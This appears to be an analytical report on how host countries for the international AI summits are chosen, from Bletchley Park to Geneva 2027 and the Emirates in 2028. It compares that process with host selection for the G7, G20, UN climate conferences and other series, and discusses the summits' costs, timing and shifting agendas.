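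The choice of the Emirates looks most like a joint decision, since India, Switzerland and the Emirates all had to accept the same order for 2027 and 2028. But these were the current host and the next two, and France, the previous host, was again not among them. If India wanted French advice, it could have sought it through the three-way cooperation between France, India and the Emirates. Macron and Modi praised that cooperation in their joint statement of February 2025 and asked officials to find projects in fields including innovation, but they did not connect it with the AI summits.

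There is better evidence that successive hosts help each other prepare. Switzerland co-chaired an Indian working group before its own turn, and the Free Press Journal reported that Parmelin has since promised India continuity. Officials who work together like this are bound to discuss who might host next. UVEK and EDA may have meant only that by "a kind of troika".

### Does a willing state that can pay get it by default?

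South Korea, France and India had no known rivals to host their summits, so each may have got the role because it was willing and nobody else came forward. The same could be true of the United Arab Emirates, but almost nothing about its offer is public.

Willingness and ability to pay do not explain how Switzerland was chosen. The Swiss departments UVEK and EDA reported that other countries were interested in hosting in 2027, and if any of them could also pay, India needed some other way to choose. By December 2025 Switzerland was willing and had found its missing money, but it still did not have India's consent. India may only have been saving the news for its own summit, but the Swiss officials did not treat their money and willingness as enough.

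Cost also does little to narrow the field of possible hosts, because summit budgets can vary widely. The Swiss departments UVEK and EDA estimated that the British summit cost about CHF 43 million, and they planned to spend about CHF 5 million on their own. Many of the countries that attended the British summit at Bletchley Park could afford the lower figure.

Money matters more as a condition a government sets for itself, as the Swiss did, than as one that others impose. India does not appear to have asked for proof of funds.

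### Have the participating states ever approved a host?

Seoul is the only summit where the participating governments named the next host in a declaration, which is the clearest sign of collective approval.

| Text | Next host named | Who signed or endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | France | 10 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China |
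| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | France | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | Many of the participants, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States and China |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mentions "future international AI Safety Summits" and "meeting again in 2024" but doesn't name the hosts. The participants agreed to the text on the day Donelan announced South Korea and France as future hosts, so the British organisers could have included both names. Instead, they named the two countries in the chair's summary, which Britain issued on its own authority.

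In that summary, Britain also wrote that participants had agreed to return to the more ambitious safety policies at the summits in South Korea and France. If this is accurate, they had accepted the plan by the end of the meeting. But this is Britain's account of the agreement, which concerned what participants would discuss at those summits.

The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both main Seoul texts. In one, the leaders looked forward to "our third gathering" in France. In the other, the ministers expected the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety before the French summit, and hoped to have proposals ready by then on when a model's risks become severe.

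This is the strongest collective support any host has received, but it came more than six months after Britain had announced France as host, so the governments were planning around a choice already made. France kept the role even though China signed neither text.

The Paris statement names India as co-chair but not as the next host. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), opens by referring to participants from more than 100 countries, a much wider group than the one in Seoul. The organisers could have sought approval for India from a smaller body, the steering committee, which had representatives from some 40 countries and international institutions and met five times before the summit. The Élysée described the committee's task as guiding the five groups that prepared the summit's results, and did not mention choosing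 a later host.

EU governments held a formal vote before the Paris summit, but it was on the summit's statement. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the procedure opened on 5 February and ended on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour. Five days later, Modi offered to host the next summit. There is no sign of a similar vote on India.

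The New Delhi declaration neither names the next host nor promises another summit. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which EU governments received on 10 February, ends with a general hope for "continued cooperation", as does the final version from the Indian Ministry of External Affairs. By then the Emirati foreign ministry had already written publicly about summits in Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028.

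India may have wanted to let Parmelin announce the news. It also had a good reason to keep the next host out of the negotiations, because any government asked to endorse the text could have objected to the choice. The endorsers included Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and all of them would have had to accept any sentence about Geneva or the Emirates. Whatever India's reason, the participants approved the summit's results without approving the next host.

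### Who could block a choice?

The sitting host can block a candidate by withholding its consent, and the candidate can withdraw, for example because it lacks the money. Other governments have no known procedure for objecting, but they can complain privately to the sitting host or threaten to stay away.

Such a threat could matter if it came from the United States or China, but no known document shows that anyone consulted either country about a host. In 2023, Britain had an obvious small group to consult. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants in a leaders' meeting on 2 November. The same ten countries, which included the United States, South Korea and France but not China, later signed the Seoul Declaration. Britain may have discussed its plan with this group before the summit. Later hosts did not need to belong to the group,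 since India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates were not in it.

For the 2027 choice, the best-documented contacts are Parmelin's talks in New Delhi. Besides Modi, the Swiss government lists the Estonian president, the Finnish prime minister, the British deputy prime minister and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, but no American or Chinese representative. Parmelin held these talks at the summit where he announced Geneva, so they don't show whom India or Switzerland had consulted in January. The unnamed countries that supported the Swiss candidacy could have included the United States or China.

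China did not sign the Seoul texts that mentioned France, and the United States did not sign the Paris statement, but neither is known to have objected to the next host. Their refusals to sign therefore do not show whether the series would go to a country that either government openly opposed, and no case has yet tested this.

An American objection would probably be harder to ignore. Ten AI companies joined the leaders' meeting at Bletchley Park, and all but the French company Mistral were American or had American owners. If the US government discouraged its companies from attending, the summit would lose many of the people other governments come to meet. A sitting host could take this risk into account without consulting the US government.

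In May 2025, UVEK and EDA described Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, in which he promised to defend American leadership in AI. But they did not discuss whether the United States would support a Swiss summit.

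## How do other international summits choose their hosts?

The G7, the G20, the UN climate conferences and the annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have a known procedure for choosing where they meet. Two series more similar to the AI summits, the Nuclear Security Summits and the REAIM summits on military AI, chose their hosts without one.

| Series | Who may bid | Who decides | How far ahead | If nobody or several come forward |
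|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Nobody bids; seven members take turns | Fixed order | Many years | Rivalry cannot arise; no known fallback |
| G20 | Members of the group whose turn it is | The group; a summit declaration then records the choice | Two to three years, most recently | The group has to agree; no known tie-break |
| UN climate conferences | Members of the regional group whose turn it is | The group by consensus, then the full conference | Usually two years | Bonn |
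| World Bank and IMF | Any member | A vote of the members | More than three years for 2029 | Most votes wins; Washington is the usual venue |
| Nuclear Security Summits | No rule | Sitting host and candidate, with the leaders' assent | Two to three years | No rule |
| REAIM | No rule | Apparently the governments already involved | Under two years | No rule |

### The G7's fixed order

The G7, a group of seven large industrialised democracies, has no treaty or permanent secretariat, but its members host in a fixed order. According to Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, the presidency rotates annually in the order France, the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. The country holding the presidency sets the year's priorities and hosts the leaders' summit. The European Union attends but does not take a turn.

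The G7 presidency rotates in a fixed order, so members don't need to campaign for it or compete for the same year. France holds it in 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's 2026 G7 Presidency* (2026). The United States should follow in 2027 and Canada in 2032.

The hosting order depends on the members staying on good terms. Russia, then a member of what was the G8, was due to host the 2014 summit in Sochi. After Russia annexed Crimea, the other leaders met in Brussels instead. They had no rule for replacing a host, but they could agree on a replacement quickly because only seven governments were involved.

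### The G20's groups

The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The German Federal Government describes it as an informal forum without permanent staff. According to the text reprinted by Market News International, the leaders at the 2011 Cannes summit named the hosts up to 2015 and agreed that later presidencies would come from "rotating regional groups", starting with the group of China, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea.

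The G20 divides its member countries into five groups, not all of them regional. According to the G20 website, one consists of Australia, Canada, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and another of India, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The European Union and the African Union belong to none. When a group's turn comes, its members are "each equally entitled" to the presidency, so they have to decide among themselves which of them takes it.

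In practice the rotation is loose. With five groups, each should wait five years between turns, but the Asian group held the presidency in 2016, 2019 and 2022. Members can also trade years, as India and Indonesia did when Indonesia took 2022 and India 2023. Every member has nonetheless had a turn. The American presidency of 2026 began the second round, according to SAIIA, a South African think tank.

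The G20 then records the result in a summit declaration. The Johannesburg declaration of November 2025, as quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, includes a commitment to meet in Britain in 2027 and South Korea in 2028. The United States boycotted the summit and objected to the declaration, and Argentina declined to endorse it. A troika of the past, present and next hosts supports the G20 presidency but does not choose the next host.

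### The World Bank and IMF vote

The World Bank and the IMF hold their joint annual meetings in Washington, where both are headquartered, two years out of three. In the third year another member country hosts, and countries compete for the role.

The United Arab Emirates won the right to host the 2029 World Bank Group and IMF meetings in Abu Dhabi with "the highest number of votes as part of an international evaluation process", according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE to host Annual Meetings of World Bank Group and IMF 2029*. It does not name the other candidates or give the vote count. Members with larger financial stakes normally have more voting power in both institutions, so the winner may not have had the support of the most countries.

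The Emirates won one large international meeting in a ballot and got another, the 2028 AI summit, without any known vote. A ballot can decide between rivals even when none will withdraw. The two institutions can also use their headquarters if a host falls through. When the pandemic stopped Morocco from hosting in 2021, they ran that year's meetings from Washington and went to Marrakech in 2023.

### The UN climate conferences

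The UN climate conferences, known as COPs (Conferences of the Parties), have the most detailed procedure for choosing hosts. These are yearly meetings of the nearly 200 parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty adopted in 1992. Hosting normally rotates among five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and "Western European and Others".

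According to UNFCCC's *How COPs are organized*, members of the group whose turn it is to host agree on a country, which sends its offer to the secretariat through the group. The full conference accepts the offer in a formal decision. The secretariat then visits the country to check that it has the buildings, equipment and money.

At UN climate conferences, the host provides the venue, services and much of the security, while the president runs the meetings and looks for agreement. One country usually does both, but Fiji presided over the 2017 conference in Bonn, and Chile kept the presidency in 2019 when the conference moved to Madrid.

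Under rule 3 of the UNFCCC's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (1996), the conference meets in Bonn, the seat of the secretariat, if no country offers to host. Governments have never adopted these rules, but they apply all of them at every conference except rule 42, on voting. One draft version of that rule would allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, while the other would require consensus on everything except financial matters. Governments never chose between them, so they have no agreed way to outvote a country that holds out.

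Groups usually settle on a host two years ahead. Early confirmation reduces logistical and financial risks and gives the secretariat time to plan, according to the report of the June 2025 talks (UNFCCC, 2025). The conference in Belém, Brazil, that November followed this timetable when it accepted Ethiopia's offer to host the 2027 conference in Addis Ababa (UNFCCC, *Dates and venues of future sessions*).

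The 2028 UN climate conference, COP33, has no host yet. Prime Minister Narendra Modi offered to hold it in India in December 2023, but his government withdrew the offer by letter in April 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW. EconoTimes' *UNFCCC Invites Asia-Pacific Group to Offer a Host for COP33* (2026) relays press reports that China has decided against hosting, which Beijing has not confirmed. Indonesia is considering a bid, according to Antara News' *Indonesia considers bid to host 2028 COP33 UN climate summit* (2026). The Asia-Pacific governments have until June 2027 to make an offer, and the conference in Addis Ababa is due to choose the host that November. If they find no host, the meeting can take place in Bonn.

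### Australia against Türkiye

Choosing a host was much harder for the 2026 conference, COP31, when it was the "Western European and Others" group's turn. Australia and Türkiye both bid in 2022, as Reuters' *COP31* reports, and neither withdrew for three years.

Australia had far more support. It proposed to hold the conference in Adelaide in partnership with Pacific island states, which are among the countries most exposed to climate change. Global Observatory's *Whose COP Is It Anyway?* (2026) cites a count of 23 supporters among the group's 28 members, and ESD News' *Australia has dropped its bid to host the COP31 climate talks* puts public supporters at 26, so Australia would have won a vote easily by either count.

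But the group decides by consensus, so Türkiye alone could block Australia. The group reached no agreement at the 2024 conference, when it would normally have chosen a host, or at the talks in June 2025. Governments at the June talks urged the group to submit an offer to host by the Belém conference, a year before the 2026 meeting was due to begin.

Because the decision required consensus, one objection was enough to send the conference to Bonn, and additional supporters were of little use to Australia once it had most of the group. The outcome depended on which country would hold out longer at the risk of a move to Bonn. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said during the Belém talks that Australia would not veto Türkiye, since he thought a move to Bonn would damage the appearance of unity. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made no similar concession. Sources told the trade publication Carbon Pulse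 that Albanese's statement "showed an opening" on which Türkiye "pounced" (*COP30*, 2025).

Bonn was the fallback, but Germany did not want the conference. A German official, Jochen Flasbarth, chaired the group's meeting on 19 November. Carbon Pulse's unnamed sources said Germany put more pressure on Australia than on Türkiye because it expected Australia to be more responsive. If they were right, Germany helped decide which country gave way, even though it had the most to lose if neither did.

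The Australian climate minister, Chris Bowen, defended the retreat by saying that Bonn would have meant a year with "no COP president in place". This was an exaggeration, because under the draft rules a president stays in office until the next conference elects a successor. When the Eastern European group could not agree on a host for 2024, AFP reported that the Emirates, which held the presidency, would preside again if the conference went to Germany. Brazil could presumably have done the same in 2026. But a conference in Bonn would have lacked a new president with a year to prepare and a reason to make it a success.

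#### What did the two sides offer each other?

A bidder that can block everyone else can ask for something in return for withdrawing. Türkiye had given up an earlier bid so that Britain could hold the 2021 conference in Glasgow. According to Global Observatory, Britain had offered Türkiye an investment conference and support for Turkish candidates for international posts.

This time Australia reportedly offered an economic package that included help for Türkiye's rare earths sector. Carbon Pulse's sources also said that Türkiye was at one point willing to withdraw if it could leave Annex I, the treaty's list of industrialised countries. Türkiye has long argued that being on the list limits its access to climate finance. Australia was prepared to support the change diplomatically, but could not make it alone because it would require amending the treaty.

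Türkiye also proposed leading the conference jointly, which Australia at first ruled out. Governments outside the group helped to mediate between the two. In *Press Conference, COP30*, published by the Australian environment department, the Turkish minister Murat Kurum thanked Azerbaijan and Brazil for mediating.

#### How did they divide the conference?

On 19 November 2025, Bowen conceded that the conference would not come to Adelaide. *Australia yields to Turkey in standoff over next climate summit* (Perry, 2025) quotes a diplomatic source who thought it would be "remarkable" if a country that no other country supported won both the venue and the presidency. On 21 November, Türkiye formally received both, though it had given away the most important part of the president's work. Germany issued the agreed text after the group met, according to Reuters (2025).

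UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025) divides the work as follows:

| Türkiye, as host and COP31 President | Australia, as "President of Negotiations" |
|---|---|
| Holds the conference and the leaders' summit | Has "exclusive authority in relation to the negotiations" |
| Signs the host agreement and handles logistics | Holds consultations during the year |
| Runs the action agenda, the programme outside the formal negotiations | Chooses the ministers and others who lead the talks on each subject |
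| Appoints the UN's high-level climate champion | Produces the draft texts |

Australia also agreed to support and chair a preparatory meeting in a Pacific island country, which kept part of its original plan.

The role of "President of Negotiations" was new, and the draft rules do not mention it. The Turkish president delegated authority to Australia. If the two countries disagreed, they were to consult until they had resolved the matter "to mutual satisfaction". The deal had no tie-break, so although it ended a dispute under a consensus rule, it still required the two countries to agree with each other.

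The full conference accepted Türkiye's offer to host but only "welcomed" the arrangement with Australia, which the regional group had endorsed. The decision came less than twelve months before the opening in Antalya, about half the usual notice.

The conference closed on 22 November 2026, two days late. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, governments agreed on 36 agenda items but not on the political statement, the Antalya Pact. The newspaper attributes the failure to disagreements over fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union's negotiating tactics, though they write for an advocacy group critical of rich countries. Neither account blames the shared leadership, and earlier conferences with a single president have also run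 late, so the outcome is weak evidence against the arrangement.

Global Observatory focuses more on the risk that other countries will follow this precedent and refuse to step aside in the hope of a reward. But Türkiye's success depended on a fallback that almost everyone disliked. Türkiye would have had much less power in a group that had a more attractive fallback or decided by vote.

### Two series without a charter

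The Nuclear Security Summits, like the AI summits, began as one leader's project. President Barack Obama held the first in Washington in April 2010 to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. There he told the other leaders that the South Korean president, Lee Myung-bak, had agreed to host the next one. The leaders named South Korea as the next host in their communiqué, and in Seoul in 2012 they named the Netherlands in the same way. Britain used a similar method at Bletchley Park, but left the future hosts out of the declaration.

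The United States, which founded the nuclear security summits, named itself host of the last one when Obama announced in a Berlin speech in June 2013 that it would hold a summit in 2016. The Dutch summit was still nine months away, so the next two hosts were publicly known early, as they later were for the AI summits in Switzerland and the Emirates. The leaders ended the series in its existing format at the 2016 meeting, so they never had to find a host to follow the United States' second turn.

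The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Britain, Kenya and Singapore as co-hosts. Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026. The first handover was easy to arrange because South Korea was already helping to run the summit. It is less clear how the organisers chose Spain, which had not co-hosted either of the earlier summits.

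South Korea was the second host of the nuclear summits, the REAIM summits and the AI summits. No two countries are known to have openly competed to host the same nuclear or REAIM summit, so these summits offer little guidance on how to choose between competitors.

### Which questions can the AI summits answer?

In practice, a candidate to host an AI summit needs at least the sitting host's acceptance, but this only partly settles who decides. The next host is usually named by the end of each summit, though there is no deadline. No rule limits who may bid, and there is no rotation from which a government could know when its turn is due.

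The AI summits have no procedure for cases where no state, or more than one, offers to host. Swiss officials reported competing candidacies for 2027, but how India dealt with them is unknown. If no state offered, the summit could not default to a secretariat's home city, because there is no secretariat.

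## What difference does the choice of host make?

The choice of host clearly affects when a summit takes place and what it costs. Its effect on the summits' topics is harder to prove, because the political climate has changed as often as the host.

### When do the summits take place?

The gap between summits has grown each time, while the notice given to hosts has varied.

| Summit | Days from naming to opening | Days since the previous summit opened |
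|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 202 | 202 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 467 | 265 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 370 | 371 |
| Geneva, June 2027 | 487 | 490 |

The count for Paris runs to 10 February, the first day of the main summit.

After Bletchley Park, CSIS reported that the summits would be held every six months. On that schedule there would have been eight by the end of June 2027 instead of five. Nobody formally gave up the schedule, but France held its summit later than announced, India held its summit a year after France's, and Switzerland's is due sixteen months after India's. No other government had the authority to hold them to a date.

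Switzerland chose its date largely to save money by holding the summit alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. In December 2025, the Swiss departments UVEK and EDA said this was the main reason Geneva would cost less than Bletchley Park or Paris, and warned that the savings would be smaller at any other time. They did not discuss whether a sixteen-month gap between summits might harm the series, although they were putting off setting their own agenda because AI was changing quickly.

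The choice of Geneva may have delayed the fifth summit by about four months. A host without an event like AI for Good to wait for might well have chosen February 2027, which would have kept to the yearly schedule of Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland probably didn't need the extra time to prepare. South Korea prepared in 202 days, though for a smaller meeting, and Swissinfo reported that Rösti had first suggested Geneva could host in 2026.

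A slow host delays the whole series, because no other country is due to hold a summit before it. Naming hosts earlier would reduce such delays. The United Arab Emirates will have had at least 22 months' notice, so it could hold its summit in January 2028, less than eight months after Geneva's.

### The cost of hosting

To show that their summit would be cheap, Swiss officials compared its budget with what Britain and France had spent on theirs. British and French sources give lower figures for that spending than the Swiss did, but each figure covers only part of the cost.

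| Summit | Swiss officials' figure | Other official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About CHF 43 million | £27.7 million, for one department |
| Paris, 2025 | €13 million without security; later about CHF 11 million | €2 million, planned by the foreign ministry |
| Geneva, 2027 | About CHF 5 million | About CHF 6 million for the main event |

The British figure comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024), an answer to a freedom of information request. The department spent about CHF 30 million on the summit in the financial year 2023/24, at the exchange rate of the time, some CHF 13 million less than the Swiss estimate. Policing and other departments' spending may account for the difference. UVEK and EDA gave no source for their figure and may also have overestimated the cost.

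The French total is even less certain. *Action extérieure de l'État* (Boyer and Lemoyne, 2024), a French Senate opinion on the 2025 budget, lists €2 million for the AI summit under the foreign ministry's protocol spending. This was one ministry's planned spending, and other offices probably paid for much of the event. The Swiss departments UVEK and EDA lowered their own estimate between May and December 2025 without explaining why or saying whether the new figure included security.

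The Senate opinion also shows that an AI summit is fairly cheap for a large diplomatic event. The foreign ministry planned to spend €20 million on the UN Ocean Conference in Nice, ten times as much as on the AI summit.

The Swiss draft budget of December 2025 came to CHF 4.9 million, or almost CHF 5.4 million with a 10 per cent reserve. The largest items included CHF 1 million for Palexpo, CHF 600,000 for security and CHF 500,000 for an events agency. UVEK and EDA planned meals for about 2,200 people, although they promised more than 10,000 attendees in their brochure for sponsors. Most of those people would attend the events around the core summit. UVEK and EDA wanted ITU and others to provide these events, and expected to put the sponsors' stands in the exhibition at AI for Good.

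These savings depend on Geneva, which has a large conference centre, many foreign missions and a UN event on AI in the same week. A government without these advantages would have to pay more or hold a smaller meeting, but nearly all governments interested in hosting could afford CHF 6 million.

### Ministers or heads of government?

To save money, UVEK and EDA recommended that the Geneva summit be a meeting of ministers. They cited Seoul as a precedent, but Yoon and Sunak had chaired a leaders' session by video at that summit. If only ministers take part in Geneva, it will be the first summit in the series without a leaders' session of any kind.

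In December 2025 the officials were still planning for ministers to attend. They budgeted CHF 200,000 for the additional security ministers would need. They mentioned that heads of state or government might come, but did not budget for the larger security operation that would require.

The Swiss government has not said publicly whether it now plans a summit of ministers or of national leaders. In August 2026, the Swiss Federal Council called the summit "high-level", which could mean either, and BAKOM used the same word two days later. The new estimate of about CHF 6 million suggests a summit of ministers, since it is only about CHF 600,000 more than the December total including its reserve. However, the estimate covers the "main event", and the government may be counting security for leaders separately.

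### Did the hosts turn the series away from safety?

Observers often attribute changes in the summits' agenda to the change of host. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, the earlier summits "reflected the character of their hosts": Bletchley Park dealt with existential risk, Seoul with innovation and security, Paris with economic and social effects, and New Delhi with development and inclusion.

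The best evidence that hosts influence what the summits cover comes from 2024. By May, South Korea had already widened the agenda, and France was planning to make safety only one of five topics in Paris. The Biden administration, which had created its own AI safety institute, was still in office in the United States, and Donald Trump did not win the presidential election until November.

France kept to its plan for the Paris summit, for which Sinha lists five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust and openness, and global governance. Sinha saw a deliberate move from safety and regulation towards innovation in the summit's structure, focus and name, all of which the host controlled.

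France also had an industry to promote. The French technology newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, described the summit as a vast publicity operation for a country that dreams of competing with the United States and China. Macron announced an investment plan on television on the Sunday evening before the leaders met.

UVEK and EDA wrote that the United States, the European Union, India, Canada and the host, France, had outbid one another in Paris with investment pledges in the hundreds of billions. If Canada had hosted instead, it would probably have talked about investment too.

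Companies and investors brought some of the new mood with them. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) compares the atmosphere to TechCrunch Disrupt, a conference for start-ups, rather than to the earlier safety events. Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, but neither reduced the enthusiasm much. Many of the same people would have gone to a summit in another country in much the same spirit.

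The AI race affected India as well. Sinha writes that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Indian news coverage turned to India's perceived failure to keep up with China, and that the government's AI programme invited bids to build Indian models. India would have had reason to emphasise innovation in 2026 even if France had not.

American policy may have influenced the New Delhi summit more than the Paris one, whose plans predated Trump's election. By February 2026, India had known for a year that the US government disliked talk of regulation. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. This is consistent with India having tried to avoid wording that Washington opposed, but no known document shows that it did.

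The change of US government did not start the shift away from safety, though it may have made that shift harder for later hosts to reverse. The choice of France and India probably mattered less than the decision to move the summit from country to country. Few countries have companies that build the most advanced models, so most possible hosts would have had more to say about access to AI, investment and practical uses than about the risks of models developed elsewhere.

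### Geneva's theme

Switzerland's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", comes with two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". This returns safety to the top of the agenda, at least in its wording.

The meaning of "safety" has changed, however. At Bletchley Park, participants asked whether developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The Swiss priority is safe use, which could cover anything from a hospital's diagnostic software to a bank's chatbot, and it places no particular demand on the companies that build the models.

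The theme seems to come from Switzerland's own interests. In June 2025, BAKOM justified the summit partly by Swiss research and innovation and partly by international law and fundamental rights. In the theme, "innovation" reflects the first reason, and "trust" is a softer version of the second. The August 2026 priorities mention neither law nor rights.

On the other hand, the theme is broad enough to suit almost any host. India could have used it without changing much of its programme. Schneider said in New Delhi that Switzerland "very much welcomes and supports" the focus of the Indian summit. According to the summary of another speech in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, he promised to ask for ideas from around the world instead of imposing an agenda. He also compared AI to the combustion engine, which needed many kinds of regulation.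 On this view, the Geneva summit would be unlikely to produce a single set of global rules.

Rösti has been more direct. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that he favours international AI governance as long as it is "minimal". In September, he told a business audience in Bern that the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Of the theme's two halves, he expected innovation to come mostly from business and research, and saw trust as the state's part, since no single country could answer the open questions about regulation.

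He was speaking to companies, and might have chosen other words at the UN. Still, the Swiss minister has so far sounded much like his French and Indian counterparts, so the hosts' characters don't seem to explain everything. If they did, Switzerland, a neutral country that advertises its connection with the Geneva Conventions, should be steering the series back towards rules. The way hosts get the role may be part of the reason they sound alike. A government that volunteers for a summit and has to find the money itself needs to justify it at home, and promising investment is an easy way to do that.

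### What do critics object to?

Konstantinos Komaitis compares the summits to the Olympic Games in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), published by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Olympic hosts generally don't recover their costs, but they compete for the Games because hosting is a matter of pride. Komaitis thinks the AI summits work the same way and are "not meant to have any real impact". He complains that civil society groups struggled to get into the Paris summit and that only governments had a say in the final statement.

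Space was one reason for the difficulty. Before the summit, Bouverot told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that the Grand Palais could not hold everyone who wanted to come. But the organisers still decided who got seats, and limited space does not explain why only governments contributed to the statement.

The Olympic comparison is less useful as an argument against informal selection, because the International Olympic Committee has a formal procedure for choosing hosts and the winners still want prestige. A formal procedure for the AI summits would not change what governments want from hosting, but it could allow others to set conditions in advance, such as places for civil society or a public report on earlier promises.

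At present the host sets its own conditions. In their brochure, UVEK and EDA promised a central role for groups outside government. They also planned to make the core summit invitation-only, with six places for each sponsor paying at least CHF 250,000. The preparatory "Road to Geneva" events are open to civil society, companies and governments, but the organisers have not explained how the results will reach the ministers.

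Sinha criticises India's government for treating international meetings as prestige projects, and the criticism applies to Switzerland too. The draft budget includes CHF 175,000 for Switzerland's visibility and an exhibition space about its AI industry, about twice the amount for the working groups' preparatory meetings. The comparison is a little unfair, because officials do most of the policy work and the budget excludes their salaries. But Swiss officials drew up these plans without having to justify them to any other government.

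A sitting host does not have to justify its choice of successor, and India never publicly explained its choice. Under the informal governance that Velasco, Schuler and colleagues described in 2026, an unsuccessful candidate has nobody to appeal to and may never learn what it should have done differently.

A change of host can also leave work unfinished. The Paris statement contains none of the proposals on severe risks that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then. France was free to drop the subject because it had never promised to continue the work South Korea and Britain had begun.

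The last objection is that the series could end for lack of a host. No country is known to have offered to host after 2028, and no government has a duty to do so. The Nuclear Security Summits stopped after the United States, which founded them, hosted for the second time. An AI summit could fail to find a host for a much smaller reason, such as a finance ministry refusing to pay.

### What are the advantages?

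Informal selection can be fast. Britain had already secured two future hosts when its own summit opened, and the first of them held its summit less than seven months later. By contrast, governments took three years to decide whether Australia or Türkiye would host the 2026 climate conference. Negotiating a treaty on how to choose AI summit hosts might have taken longer than organising the first three summits.

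This advantage has shrunk. Switzerland waited almost eight months for India's consent, then set a date sixteen months after the announcement. The UN climate conferences usually name their hosts two years ahead, so the Geneva summit no longer differs much from them. The notice for the Emirates summit is roughly the same as theirs.

The method also selects governments that want the job and lets them set their own priorities, which Velasco, Martinet and colleagues saw as a merit of the series in 2025. A fixed rotation would eventually give the summit to a government that saw it as a burden. In Switzerland, by contrast, the business association Digitalswitzerland presented plans for an AI skills campaign nine months before the summit. At the same event in Bern, Rösti said the Swiss could be a little proud of following countries as large as Britain, France and India. Komaitis distrusts this kind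 of pride, but it also motivates ministries and companies to do the work.

More countries have taken part as the summits have moved between hosts. Twenty-eight countries attended the first summit, and 90 endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. Sinha wanted the Indian summit to do more for open-source AI and for languages other than English, which the British organisers would have been less likely to prioritise. The hosts deserve only part of the credit for the wider participation, because growing interest in AI would have brought in more governments anyway.

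The hosts come from fewer regions than the participants. The six hosts from Britain to the United Arab Emirates alternate between "Western European and Others" and Asia-Pacific, two of the five regional groups used for the UN climate conferences. No country from Africa, Eastern Europe or Latin America has hosted or is due to host. Under a strict rotation among the five groups, each of those regions would have hosted by the fifth summit.
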